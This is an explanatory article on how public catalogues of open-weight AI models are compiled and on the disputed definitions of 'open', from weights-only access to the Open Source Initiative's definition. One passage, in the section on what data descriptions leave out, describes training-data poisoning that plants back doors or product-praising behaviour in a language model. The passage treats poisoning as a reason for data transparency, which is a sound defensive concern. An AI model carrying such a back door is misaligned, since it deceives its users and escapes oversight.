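# How public catalogues of open-weight AI models are compiled and what counts as open

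## What a developer releases and what a catalogue records

An AI language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which fragment is likely to come next. It does this using weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let outsiders use the model only through a service, if at all. These models are called closed, while those whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight. There are too many open-weight models for anyone to follow unaided, so companies, research groups and universities keep public catalogues that list who made each model, when, how large it is and on what terms people may use it.

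The people who compile these catalogues disagree about which models count as open. Much of the disagreement arises because developers often publish some parts of a model and withhold others.

### The parts of a release

In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a model called *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models post their files. The release consists mostly of weights, and the main set is fifteen files totalling about 65 gigabytes. The file listing also includes a two-kilobyte configuration file, a 28-megabyte tokenizer, a licence, a 201-byte usage policy and a README that describes the model. It doesn't include any training data or training code.

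Weights are a very long list of numbers. To use them, a person also needs the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation and shows where each weight goes, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model works on. Users can run the calculation with either OpenAI's own reference code or free general-purpose software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the probability that the model gives to every possible next piece of text.

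Anyone who has those things, and a big enough computer, can run the model privately, train it further and look inside it while it runs. Their version also stays fixed, whereas developers change closed models, sometimes without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which performance shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 part of that test, because both GPT-3.5 versions have gone offline.

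A closed model is enough for many purposes. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers can question a closed model and study its answers. But most of the studies in CSET's sample that trained a model further or examined its internals needed the weights.

Training code and training data matter to people who want to rebuild a model or work out why it behaves as it does, but they aren't needed to run it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) notes that a model can't be replicated without the entire original training data, even if the developer has published everything else. Solaiman lists several reasons developers withhold these parts: intellectual property, privacy and consent for data, and competition and fear of misuse for code. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* discloses that the model's training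 text was mostly English, with a focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge. That description is little help to someone who wants to check whether the training data included the questions in a test.

Documentation ranges from a technical paper to a model card, a short description that accompanies the files. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card should cover the model's intended uses and limits, its training method and datasets, and its evaluation results. Cards are optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. People can still run a model without one, but they have to discover its weaknesses themselves.

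The licence sets the legal terms of a release. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows nearly any use, including commercial use. Meta attaches conditions to its Llama models, so a company may have the weights and still lack permission to use them as it wants.

Publishing a component of a model does not mean everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up to Solaiman's paper, treats access as separate from release and counts the machines needed to serve a model's weights among the resources that determine who can use them. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a modest requirement for the field but well beyond most home computers.

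### From private models to full release

The idea that release is a gradient comes from Solaiman's paper, which distinguishes six levels among systems announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (a channel that other people's software uses to send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a later version with seven levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The table below follows this later version, except that the example in the last row comes from Solaiman.

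| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to specific needs through the API | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
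| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download and run everything, within the limits of the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download, run, change and share everything | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The top four rows are closed models. Bengio and colleagues observe that most of what people call "open source" AI belongs in the fifth row, because the developers have published the weights but not the training code or data.

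The two versions of the gradient place BLOOM, a model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, differently. Solaiman counted it as fully open because its makers had released all the components. Bengio and colleagues put it one step lower because its licence restricts some uses. Neither placement is a mistake, since Solaiman sorted models by what people can obtain, while the later table also considers what they may do with it. A model can be more open in one of these respects than in the other. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, belongs in the same row as Llama 4 even though its licence is far looser. A single scale from closed to open is therefore a poor fit for a model with a permissive licence and undisclosed data.

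A model can also become more open over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, so the correct label for it changed during that period. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Making a model less open is close to impossible, because taking the files off a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

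### Base models and derivatives

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most people who want their own model therefore start from someone else's weights. The model they start from is called the base model, and the model they make is called a derivative.

Hugging Face sorts derivatives of a model into four kinds. In September 2025, weeks after OpenAI released *gpt-oss-120b*, the model's page listed 62 finetunes, which are versions that have been trained further, and 21 adapters, which are small add-on files that alter the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. It also listed 54 quantizations, which store the weights with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and two merges, which combine the weights of several models into one.

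Older and more popular families have far more derivatives. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day.

Each derivative normally has its own page, which inflates any count of "models". Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. By August 2026 the site had 2.96 million model repositories (a repository is the folder of files behind one page), according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Lambert and Brand (2026), who study which open models people adopt, limit themselves to about 1,500 that they regard as the main ones. Anyone compiling a catalogue has to decide early whether to count a quantized copy of a model as a separate model.

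### One entry, field by field

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps one of the most widely used catalogues, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). It covers closed models as well as open-weight ones. Epoch AI's guide to the fields, written when the catalogue held 3,731 models, uses Meta's Llama 2-70B as its worked example. These are the main fields for that model:

| Field | Entry for Llama 2-70B | Fact or judgement |
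|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta AI | Fact, once the compilers have settled on one name for each organisation |
| Date | 18 July 2023 | Fact, given a rule about which date counts |
| Size | 70 billion parameters | Fact if the developer reports it, otherwise an estimate |
| Access and licence | Open weights (restricted use) | Access is a fact; the description of the licence is a judgement |
| Base model | Blank | Fact if the developer discloses it |
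| Source | Meta's paper on Llama 2 | Fact, though the compilers choose which document is best |

Even the simple fields depend on conventions. The date may be that of publication, announcement or release. If Epoch AI knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which looks as exact in a spreadsheet as a known date. A blank under "base model" can mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, as Meta did, or that nobody recorded the base model. Only 19% of the entries had that field filled in, compared with 64% for size and 77% for access.

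Even a model's size can have several correct values, as gpt-oss-120b shows. The name suggests 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, in practice its weights). The description on Hugging Face gives 117 billion, and OpenAI's technical documentation gives 116.8 billion. The documentation also lists 5.1 billion parameters as active at any one step, because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each piece of text. Users need the total to work out whether the model will fit in memory, and the active count to estimate how much calculation each word takes.

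Licence and access need the most interpretation. Epoch AI's guide treats the licence as part of access rather than as a separate field. It sorts downloadable models into unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial, so somebody has to read each licence and decide whether its conditions amount to a restriction. That decision is not straightforward for gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) places the model under both Apache 2.0 and OpenAI's own usage policy. On Hugging Face, the uploader fills in the licence field, which for this model reads "apache-2.0". The compilers of the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue with academic backing in the Netherlands, ask whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, including the data and the training code. In their entry, *GPT OSS*, they note that Apache 2.0 applies only to the model weights.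 Both records are accurate, but they give readers different impressions of the release.

The same entry lists the base model as "undefined". OpenAI describes a further stage of training after the main one, so an earlier version must have existed, but the company published only the finished model. Under the index's rules, when the distinction between a base model and a finished one does not apply, the base-model fields repeat the answers for the finished model. The entry therefore shows base-model weights as available, with a link to the finished model's files. The convention is reasonable, but it could easily mislead someone looking for the earlier version.

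Some fields are estimates from start to finish. For the amount of calculation that went into training Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI's notes work out two figures. One multiplies the hours that Meta's chips ran by their likely speed and comes to about 7.7 × 10²³ operations. The other uses a standard rule, six operations per parameter per piece of training text:

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (2 × 10¹² pieces of text) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

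The two differ by about 9%, which is close for this kind of work. Meta had disclosed an unusual amount about Llama 2-70B, which Epoch AI calls one of the best-documented recent models.

### Who uses catalogues

Software developers use catalogues to choose a model. On Hugging Face they can filter by licence, task or base model, and a company that plans to sell a product may start by discarding every model with a non-commercial licence. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who designed the European index, found that people often wanted something more specific than a large table, such as the best models for use in education or a quick list of those that come with source code and scientific documentation.

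Researchers use catalogues to find models that suit an experiment, and they also study the catalogue data itself. Lambert and Brand combine downloads, derivatives and other measures to trace which countries' models people build on. Epoch AI uses its own catalogue to research the cost of developing models, and says that policymakers and journalists are among those who have found the data valuable. Governments get some catalogue data through other organisations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, retrieves records from Hugging Face for its AI observatory, using a process described in its *Hugging Face Methodological note*. Bengio and colleagues relied on Epoch AI's figures when they told governments that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones.

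All these users rely on somebody else's decision about what "open" means, and Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that there is no agreed definition. Three views are in use. The first is that a model is open if anyone can download its weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, holds that AI is open source only if people are free to use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Others think that openness comes in degrees and score each part of a release separately, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis does on a scale from 0 to 3 in its *Openness Index Methodology*.

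## The view that a model is open if its weights can be downloaded

The simplest view is that a model is open if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence and whatever else the developer keeps back. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* grades much more than this, but still treats public access to the weights as the "normal" view of openness. Policymakers have used the same criterion. A 2024 report from the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, covers models with "widely available model weights".

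The view's main attraction is that people can check whether a model qualifies by trying to download it, without interpreting a licence or deciding how fully a developer must describe its training data. A few developers post weights but make people apply for them, which makes their models harder to classify. The *Criteria for inclusion* of another catalogue, Foundation Model Tracker, puts these models in a category between "available" and "not available". A compiler can still check whether the weights are obtainable by applying for them.

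A developer also loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. OpenAI can alter a closed model, withdraw it or refuse to serve a particular customer, but it has no such control over a copy of gpt-oss-120b on someone else's computer. The licence may forbid certain uses, but OpenAI would have to discover a breach and then enforce the terms. Publishing the training code and data as well would help researchers, but it wouldn't change who controls the copies. So for anyone who worries mainly about misuse, or about depending on a supplier, the weights matter more than the rest of the release.

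Most of what people want to do with a model also requires having the weights. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise social scientists to start with open models. Researchers can share the frozen weights with anyone who wants to repeat a study, and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Stoltz and colleagues accept that Llama isn't strictly open source, but still consider open weights a good start.

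### What researchers can do with the weights

Michaelov and colleagues make the scientific case in the most detail. Their definition is stricter than "downloadable" because it also requires the parts needed to run the weights. They examine what a scientist can safely conclude from experiments on closed and open-weight models, and identify three problems with the closed ones.

Closed models change or disappear, as the prime-number test illustrated. A chat service may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to its language model, and outsiders can't tell which part produced a given answer. A high score in arithmetic, for example, may come from the calculator. With the weights, a researcher can run the language model without these additions.

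Most closed services also return only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether a model gives "leaves", which is odd but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible. The model's written answer may not show this, because its first choice could be another word. The researcher needs the probability of each word, which open weights provide. Asking the model which word fits better would instead test its ability to answer questions about language, and earlier work suggests that larger and more heavily trained models have an advantage at this.

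Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for measuring how a model behaves and comparing it with other models. Closed models could in principle be enough too, but only if their developers fixed the problems that now make them unsuitable. Closed models are no use for explaining behaviour by examining a model's internal workings, while open weights are sometimes enough. Closed models are still suitable for showing that some system can do a task at all, or for producing answers that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs.

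Researchers can't trace a model's behaviour back to its training data with the weights alone. They often also need the data itself and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Stronger conclusions may require several training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Few developers publish any of this. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families that come with data, code and checkpoints.

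Withheld training data also makes ordinary test scores harder to interpret, because if the test questions were in the training data, a model may score well by remembering the answers. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that open weights are sufficient for evaluation. That conclusion is sound for studying what a model does with a given input, but much less so for inferring its ability from a high score.

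### How Epoch AI selects and codes models

Epoch AI's database records whether a model's weights can be downloaded, but it also includes closed models. An automated search looks for new models each week, and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI aims to include major models within two weeks of release, though less prominent ones can take months to appear.

Epoch AI then requires reliable documentation that a candidate model exists and is relevant to machine learning, a component that learns, and evidence that somebody trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines that learned, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own. An early theoretical work on such machines doesn't, despite its historical importance, because it reports no trained model.

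When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers the version that took the most calculation to train. Smaller versions may get entries if they are notable in their own right. A model counts as notable if it meets any of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is more
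- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task
- historical significance, or equal importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The page that presents the data still gives the citation threshold as 1,000, so anyone reusing the "notable" label should check which rule applied.

The accessibility field has six possible values. Epoch AI's guide prints their definitions beside the field for training code, apparently by mistake. The examples below come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table of model scores.

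| Value | What the public can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Download the weights and use them freely | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
| Open weights (restricted use) | Download the weights, with limits on use | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) |
| Open weights (non-commercial) | Download the weights for non-commercial use | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| API access | Use the model only through an API, and possibly a hosted service too | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
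| Hosted access (no API) | Use the model only through a hosted service | Inflection-1 (Inflection AI) |
| Unreleased | Nothing | AI Co-Mathematician (Google DeepMind) |

On the weights-only view, the top three rows are open and the bottom three are closed. Within the top three, Epoch AI codes gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted, despite OpenAI's separate usage policy. It codes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted but Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted, although all three are open-weight models. The table doesn't include the reasons, so a reader would have to compare the licences to learn whether Moonshot changed its terms or Epoch AI changed its interpretation.

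Most entries also carry a confidence rating. "Confident" means the recorded numbers are accurate to within a factor of 3, "Likely" to within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" to within a factor of 30. Since June 2024 Epoch AI has defined the ratings as 90% confidence intervals, so it expects about one true value in ten to fall outside the range. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, also lists the label "Unverified" for entries that the database manager hasn't yet reviewed.

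These ratings cover training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), model size and the quantity of training data, but not accessibility. In the May 2026 table, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is rated "Confident", but its accessibility field is blank. A user who filtered the table for open weights would miss that model.

### How the ATOM list works

For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) set out to measure which open language models people adopt, so they needed a list of relevant models. Interconnects, the publication they write for, estimates that developers upload 1,000 to 2,000 models to Hugging Face every day.

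Lambert and Brand keep a model if its weights are on Hugging Face, it appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it takes in text and produces text. A model that also accepts images can qualify. They exclude image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can compare, for example in a search engine. They then choose the prominent models from those that remain. This is a matter of judgement, but they publish the list so that others can check it.

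Lambert and Brand ignore licences and disclosure. Their list includes Mistral Large 2, for instance, although Epoch AI codes it as non-commercial, and two versions of it are among the most downloaded models of their size. Lambert and Brand say "open-weight" is the most precise term for what they track.

Lambert and Brand sort the models into seven size classes: under 1 billion parameters, 1–5 billion, 7–9 billion, 10–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–250 billion and above 250 billion. The 7–9 billion class is narrow because so many popular models fall within it, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. As written, the classes leave out six-billion-parameter models such as Yi 6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Models are classified by total parameters, so DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, goes in the top class even though only 37 billion are active at each step.

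Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its page names a model on the list as its base. They leave out copies that someone has merely converted to run on a home computer, because small, popular models have a great many of them.

The list grew from 1,152 models at the time of Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* to about 1,500 when the report came out. By August 2026, Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* put it at a "core few thousand". A comparison between two dates may therefore reflect changes in the list as well as in what it tracks.

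### How selection rules shape the findings

OpenAI leads the world in open-model downloads only if GPT-2 is counted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published a chart showing OpenAI far ahead. Interconnects traced the result to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which the ATOM rules exclude. Google's total also depends on the rules, because its most downloaded models are mainly image-recognition models and small language models of an older type, which the ATOM list leaves out.

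The exclusions suit the purpose of Lambert and Brand, who argue that small specialised models, such as classifiers, can dominate download figures while having little effect on technical progress. But these models may be useful in search engines and spam filters. A government that wanted to know whose models its companies depend on would need to count them, so the ATOM list would mislead it.

Assigning each model to the region of its developer's headquarters also leaves out information. Lambert and Brand call this method an imperfect proxy and use only three regions, the United States, China and Europe. None of these covers the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which made the Falcon models. They list AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States, and Hugging Face, which has its head office in New York, under Europe. Epoch AI allows more than one country per model and records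 BLOOM under both France and the United States.

Classifying a model by its developer's headquarters also leaves out which model it was built from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the most downloaded models in its size class, is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further. The ATOM rule counts it as Chinese, although an American company did most of the training. Such cases are too small to reverse the report's main finding, a large Chinese lead in downloads, but they matter more to someone asking where the underlying technology came from.

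Epoch AI's inclusion rules can also affect the measured share of open models. In *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*, Cottier, You and Martemianova (2024) counted 84 such models, defining "large-scale" as at least 10²³ operations of training compute. They included only models whose compute Epoch AI knew or could estimate, and closed developers often disclose too little for an estimate. In the May 2026 table, for example, the compute field is blank for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but filled in for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. If the same was true in 2024, the rule excluded more closed models than open ones, and the real open share was below half.

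A catalogue that records only whether people can download a model's weights misses some changes, such as the decline in the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads across the whole of Hugging Face, found that this share fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Under the weights-only criterion, all the downloads in both years count as downloads of open models.

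### The objection about open source's good name

Critics say this view lends the reputation of open-source software to companies that withhold almost everything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, writes that open-weight models trade on open source's good reputation while bringing people few of its benefits. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld complain that Meta markets Llama as open source when very little of it is open except the weights, which they call "the most inscrutable component".

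A contributor to an Open Source Initiative discussion, *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, contrasts Llama's weights with the source code of the database program PostgreSQL. If every working copy of PostgreSQL vanished, the contributor could rebuild it at once from the source code. Nobody outside Meta could do the same for Llama's weights, because Meta has not released the training data and code.

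Marcus goes too far in saying that open weights offer few of the advantages. People have made more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and scientists can run experiments on open-weight models that they can't run on closed ones. The critics have a stronger argument about transparency, since a developer can publish every weight and still reveal almost nothing about how it made the model.

Defenders reply that the term "open-weight" is accurate because it means only that the weights are available. The contributor with the PostgreSQL example accepts this, and suggests "open weights, free weights, open model" as honest names for such releases. The objection is then to calling these models open source, which someone who holds the weights-only view need not do.

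In practice, people don't distinguish between the terms. Lambert and Brand use "open models" and "open-weight language models" interchangeably. Epoch AI's table codes Google's Gemma 2 9B as "Open weights (restricted use)", but the description in the same row calls it an "open source model". A careful definition has limited effect if the compilers of catalogues use the broader term themselves.

Besides objecting to the name, the Open Source Initiative says in a statement quoted by IT-Online that open weights may be enough for some low-stakes uses, but not for healthcare, self-driving vehicles or decisions about financial risk. It argues that accountability in those areas requires knowing how the developer built the model and what data it used.

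## The view that open means free to use, study, change and share

The Open Source Initiative calls an AI system open source only if people are free to use, study, change and share it. Free-software campaigners drew up these four freedoms for ordinary programs, and the Initiative has maintained a definition of open-source software since 1998. A program that meets this definition comes with source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, so anyone with the skill can see how it works and change it.

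Training produces a model's weights, and someone who reads them learns almost nothing about what the model will do. The Open Source Initiative therefore had to decide what people need besides the weights to study and change an AI system. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part in the work, according to the Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The Initiative's board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

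### What the definition requires

Under the Open Source Initiative's text, people must be able to use an open-source AI system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission". They must also be able to study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and pass it on with or without changes. To do this they need what the text calls the "preferred form to make modifications". For a program that form is source code. For a machine-learning system it has three parts:

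| Component | What the developer must provide | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data information | A complete description of the training data, with lists of the data that others can download or buy and where to get it | Terms approved by the Initiative |
| Code | All the code used to prepare the data, train the system and run it | Licences approved by the Initiative |
| Parameters | The weights and any other settings | Terms approved by the Initiative |

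The wording differs between "terms" and "licences" because the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, there may be nothing to license. Either way, the Open Source Initiative asks in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* for an explicit statement that the parameters are free for everyone. A developer may still require people who publish modified versions to use the same terms, as some software licences do.

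The requirement for training code goes further than the definition of open-source software, which lets a program depend on a proprietary compiler. A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run, and programmers can usually switch to another because compilers are standardised. Training code isn't standardised in this way, and outsiders can't repeat the developer's training without it.

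These requirements apply to a whole system, a model or a set of weights. A developer can't avoid them by describing a release as "open-source weights". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has an Apache 2.0 licence, but it doesn't meet the requirements because it came without training code or a full account of its data.

### Why the answer is yes or no

OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank that works on openness in technology policy, considers the most crucial aspect of the definition to be that it does not recognise degrees of openness. It argues that people either have the four freedoms or don't, and that talk of gradients distracts from whether they do. Someone building a product on another company's model needs permission to use it, change it and distribute the result, and having only two of those permissions is little help.

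A yes-or-no test still allows variety. In a 2025 talk, Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, compared the test to a threshold. He said that Linux and BSD, two families of operating system, have quite different licences, and both count as open source. Jordan Maris, the Initiative's EU policy analyst, added that lawmakers need a clear line when they give open-source AI special treatment, as the European Union does.

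The requirement for data information is open to interpretation. The information must be "sufficiently detailed" for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". The Open Source Initiative explains that a skilled person is someone with the current knowledge and experience for the job, but it gives no measure of equivalence. Two models might get similar test scores but behave differently outside those tests. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to judge whether the information is detailed enough, a judgement the weights-only view doesn't require. The Initiative won't make that judgement for them, since it reviews legal documents but does not certify individual AI systems or software projects.

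### Testing the licences

Licences are easier to judge than data descriptions, because most cases depend on the first freedom, the freedom to use the model. The table gives the relevant wording from five licences. Its last column covers only that freedom, so a "yes" doesn't mean that the model meets the whole definition.

| Licence | A model released under it | Deciding words | Free to use for any purpose? |
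|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | People may deal in the software "without restriction" | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-120b | The permission is "perpetual, worldwide" and "irrevocable" | Yes |
| Llama 2 licence | Llama 2 | Companies with over "700 million monthly active users" must "request a license from Meta" | No |
| Qwen licence | Qwen2.5-72B | Commercial products with over "100 million monthly active users" need a separate licence | No |
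| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Very large commercial products must "prominently display" the model's name | Arguable |

Meta's limit affects very few companies, and only those that had passed 700 million users when Meta released the model, so a start-up that grows later is unaffected. Alibaba's limit for Qwen2.5-72B is lower and has no such cut-off date, so a successful start-up could later need Alibaba's permission to continue. Neither clause meets the definition, because some users have to ask permission. Maris also objects to such limits because governments favour open-source AI in the hope that it will help research and economic growth, and limits on commercial use work against that.

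Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is harder to classify. Companies whose products pass 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must show the name "Kimi K2" to their users, but they don't have to ask Moonshot for anything. One could read this as a requirement to give credit, which open-source licences often include, or as a burden that falls only on big companies. Epoch AI's "restricted use" label for Kimi K2 Thinking fits the second reading.

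Another problem with Llama is its list of forbidden uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) describes similar restrictions in the licences for Google's Gemma and many of DeepSeek's models, such as bans on generating harmful content. It also discusses Responsible AI Licenses, a group of licences written to prevent harmful uses. BLOOM has one of these licences.

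Open-source software has never allowed licences to ban harmful uses. Clause 6 of the software definition, which a contributor cites in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, is headed "No Discrimination Against Fields of Endeavor". A licence that bars surveillance or crime prediction discriminates against a field, even if people object to that field. Many people would still see such a ban as an improvement, and PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences forbid unethical uses.

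The Initiative responds to worries about harm by saying that responsible development and government regulation are a separate discussion, and that nothing in the definition stops a developer from following ethical principles. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind the four freedoms, called Responsible AI Licenses "nonfree and unethical", as Slashdot reported in *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It objects partly because these licences don't require developers to provide what users need to control their own computing, including the complete training inputs.

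*The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness in AI* (2024), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, accepts that such licences probably fail the traditional test, but notes that developers use them for a substantial proportion of the models they share and that some people see this as a meaningful form of openness. A catalogue that followed the Initiative strictly would put BLOOM, which comes with its data and code, in the same category as a model that comes with neither.

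### The compromise on data

The Initiative had more trouble with training data than with any other part of the definition. It settled on requiring information about the data and, at least in the text of the definition, not the data itself. Its published answers divide training data into four classes:

- open data, which anyone may copy and pass on
- public data, which anyone can inspect for as long as it stays online
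- obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee
- unshareable data, such as personal medical records

According to these answers, developers must share the open data, say where to find the public and obtainable data, and describe the unshareable data in detail. This is stricter than the definition, which asks only for descriptions and lists. Suppose a company owns a collection of text that it could lawfully publish but would rather keep to itself. A full description might satisfy the definition's wording, but the answers suggest that the company would have to publish the text. The difference matters because competition is one of the usual reasons for keeping data secret.

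The Initiative compromised mainly because developers can't lawfully share a lot of useful data. Patients may agree to let researchers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to publication. European copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but doesn't let them redistribute it. Countries also disagree about what is in the public domain. Italy, for example, claims a state copyright in Michelangelo's David. And a very large dataset will almost certainly contain some copyrighted work by accident. The Initiative doesn't think a model should lose its open-source status when someone discovers such work.

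The Initiative also believes a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed developers trained on everything else. In *Training data access*, another thread on its forum, a contributor argues that the open-source community would be giving up copyright exceptions that suit it very well. Open Future agreed in 2024 that open material alone was too scarce and too uniform for training large models. That has become less certain. The Initiative's list of encouraging developments in 2025 includes the Common Pile, a truly open dataset from the research group EleutherAI, and the OLMo models, which it describes as trained entirely on open datasets.

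The Initiative also argues that people don't need the original data to change a model. Volunteers who examined existing systems for the Initiative considered the code for training and data processing more important. The huge number of Qwen derivatives supports the argument about data, since their makers worked without Alibaba's training data, but most of them worked without its training code too. If the definition should require only what people use to modify a model, it requires too much, because the weights and some general-purpose software are usually enough. The freedom to study is a better reason to require information about the data, but critics ask why a description should be enough for that.

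### What a description leaves out

Allbery (2025), a developer of the Debian operating system, accepted on the project's mailing list that weights are sufficient for some modifications. But Allbery expects source code to also let people audit a program and see how its makers constructed it. Weights don't show, for example, what choices a model's developer made when labelling the data.

Allbery's main practical worry is tampering. Someone who controls a small part of a language model's training data can plant a back door that makes the model respond to certain prompts in a way the attacker chose. A company could use the same method to make a model praise its products. Finding the planted data in a huge dataset would be hard, but people could build tools to search for it. With a smaller model, they could then remove that data and train again. With only the weights, they would have to work backwards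 from the model's behaviour.

According to the Initiative's report, its transparency requirements make it possible to check for data poisoning, among other things. Outsiders can do this only for data they can obtain. For unshareable data, they have only the developer's description, which wouldn't mention poisoning that the developer had planted or failed to notice. The Initiative suggests that a hospital could use a good description to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. This would give the hospital a useful, similar model, but it wouldn't reveal what was wrong with the first one.

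Bradley Kuhn, a long-standing free-software advocate, criticises the definition for not requiring reproducibility, the ability of outsiders to repeat the training and get the same model. In an item in the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), Kuhn calls this a "fatal oversight" and attributes it to a belief that a definition would be pointless if no existing system could meet it. The Initiative replies that its software definition has never required reproducibility either, and that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run exactly. *Training data access* argues that it is wrong to compare a model to a program whose source code is missing, because a model performs exactly the same calculations whether or not anyone knows its training data.

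The point about exact repetition is a good answer to Kuhn but a weaker one to Allbery, who wants to inspect the data and, for smaller models, retrain without the bad parts. Neither requires an identical copy. A rule requiring the data would also still have left some models eligible for the label. Pythia and OLMo both passed the Initiative's trial of the definition, and both come with their training data.

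### The Free Software Foundation and Debian

The Free Software Foundation set up a working group on the question, which announced preliminary conclusions in October 2024. Under these, a machine-learning application is free only if its software, training data and related scripts all respect the four freedoms. The Foundation still held this view in 2025, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. It wanted users to be able to retrain a system from scratch as well as add further training. It also acknowledged that the parts of a system that aren't software have no equivalent of source code, which is close to the Initiative's starting point.

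The two organisations disagree about whether a model should be called free or open source when its developer has a good reason to withhold training data. According to the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, the Foundation would label a model trained on private patient records nonfree, though it thinks using the model may be excusable. The Initiative would count such a model as open source if its developers met the other requirements. Both accept that there can be good reasons to build and use it, and one participant in the thread thought their views were close.

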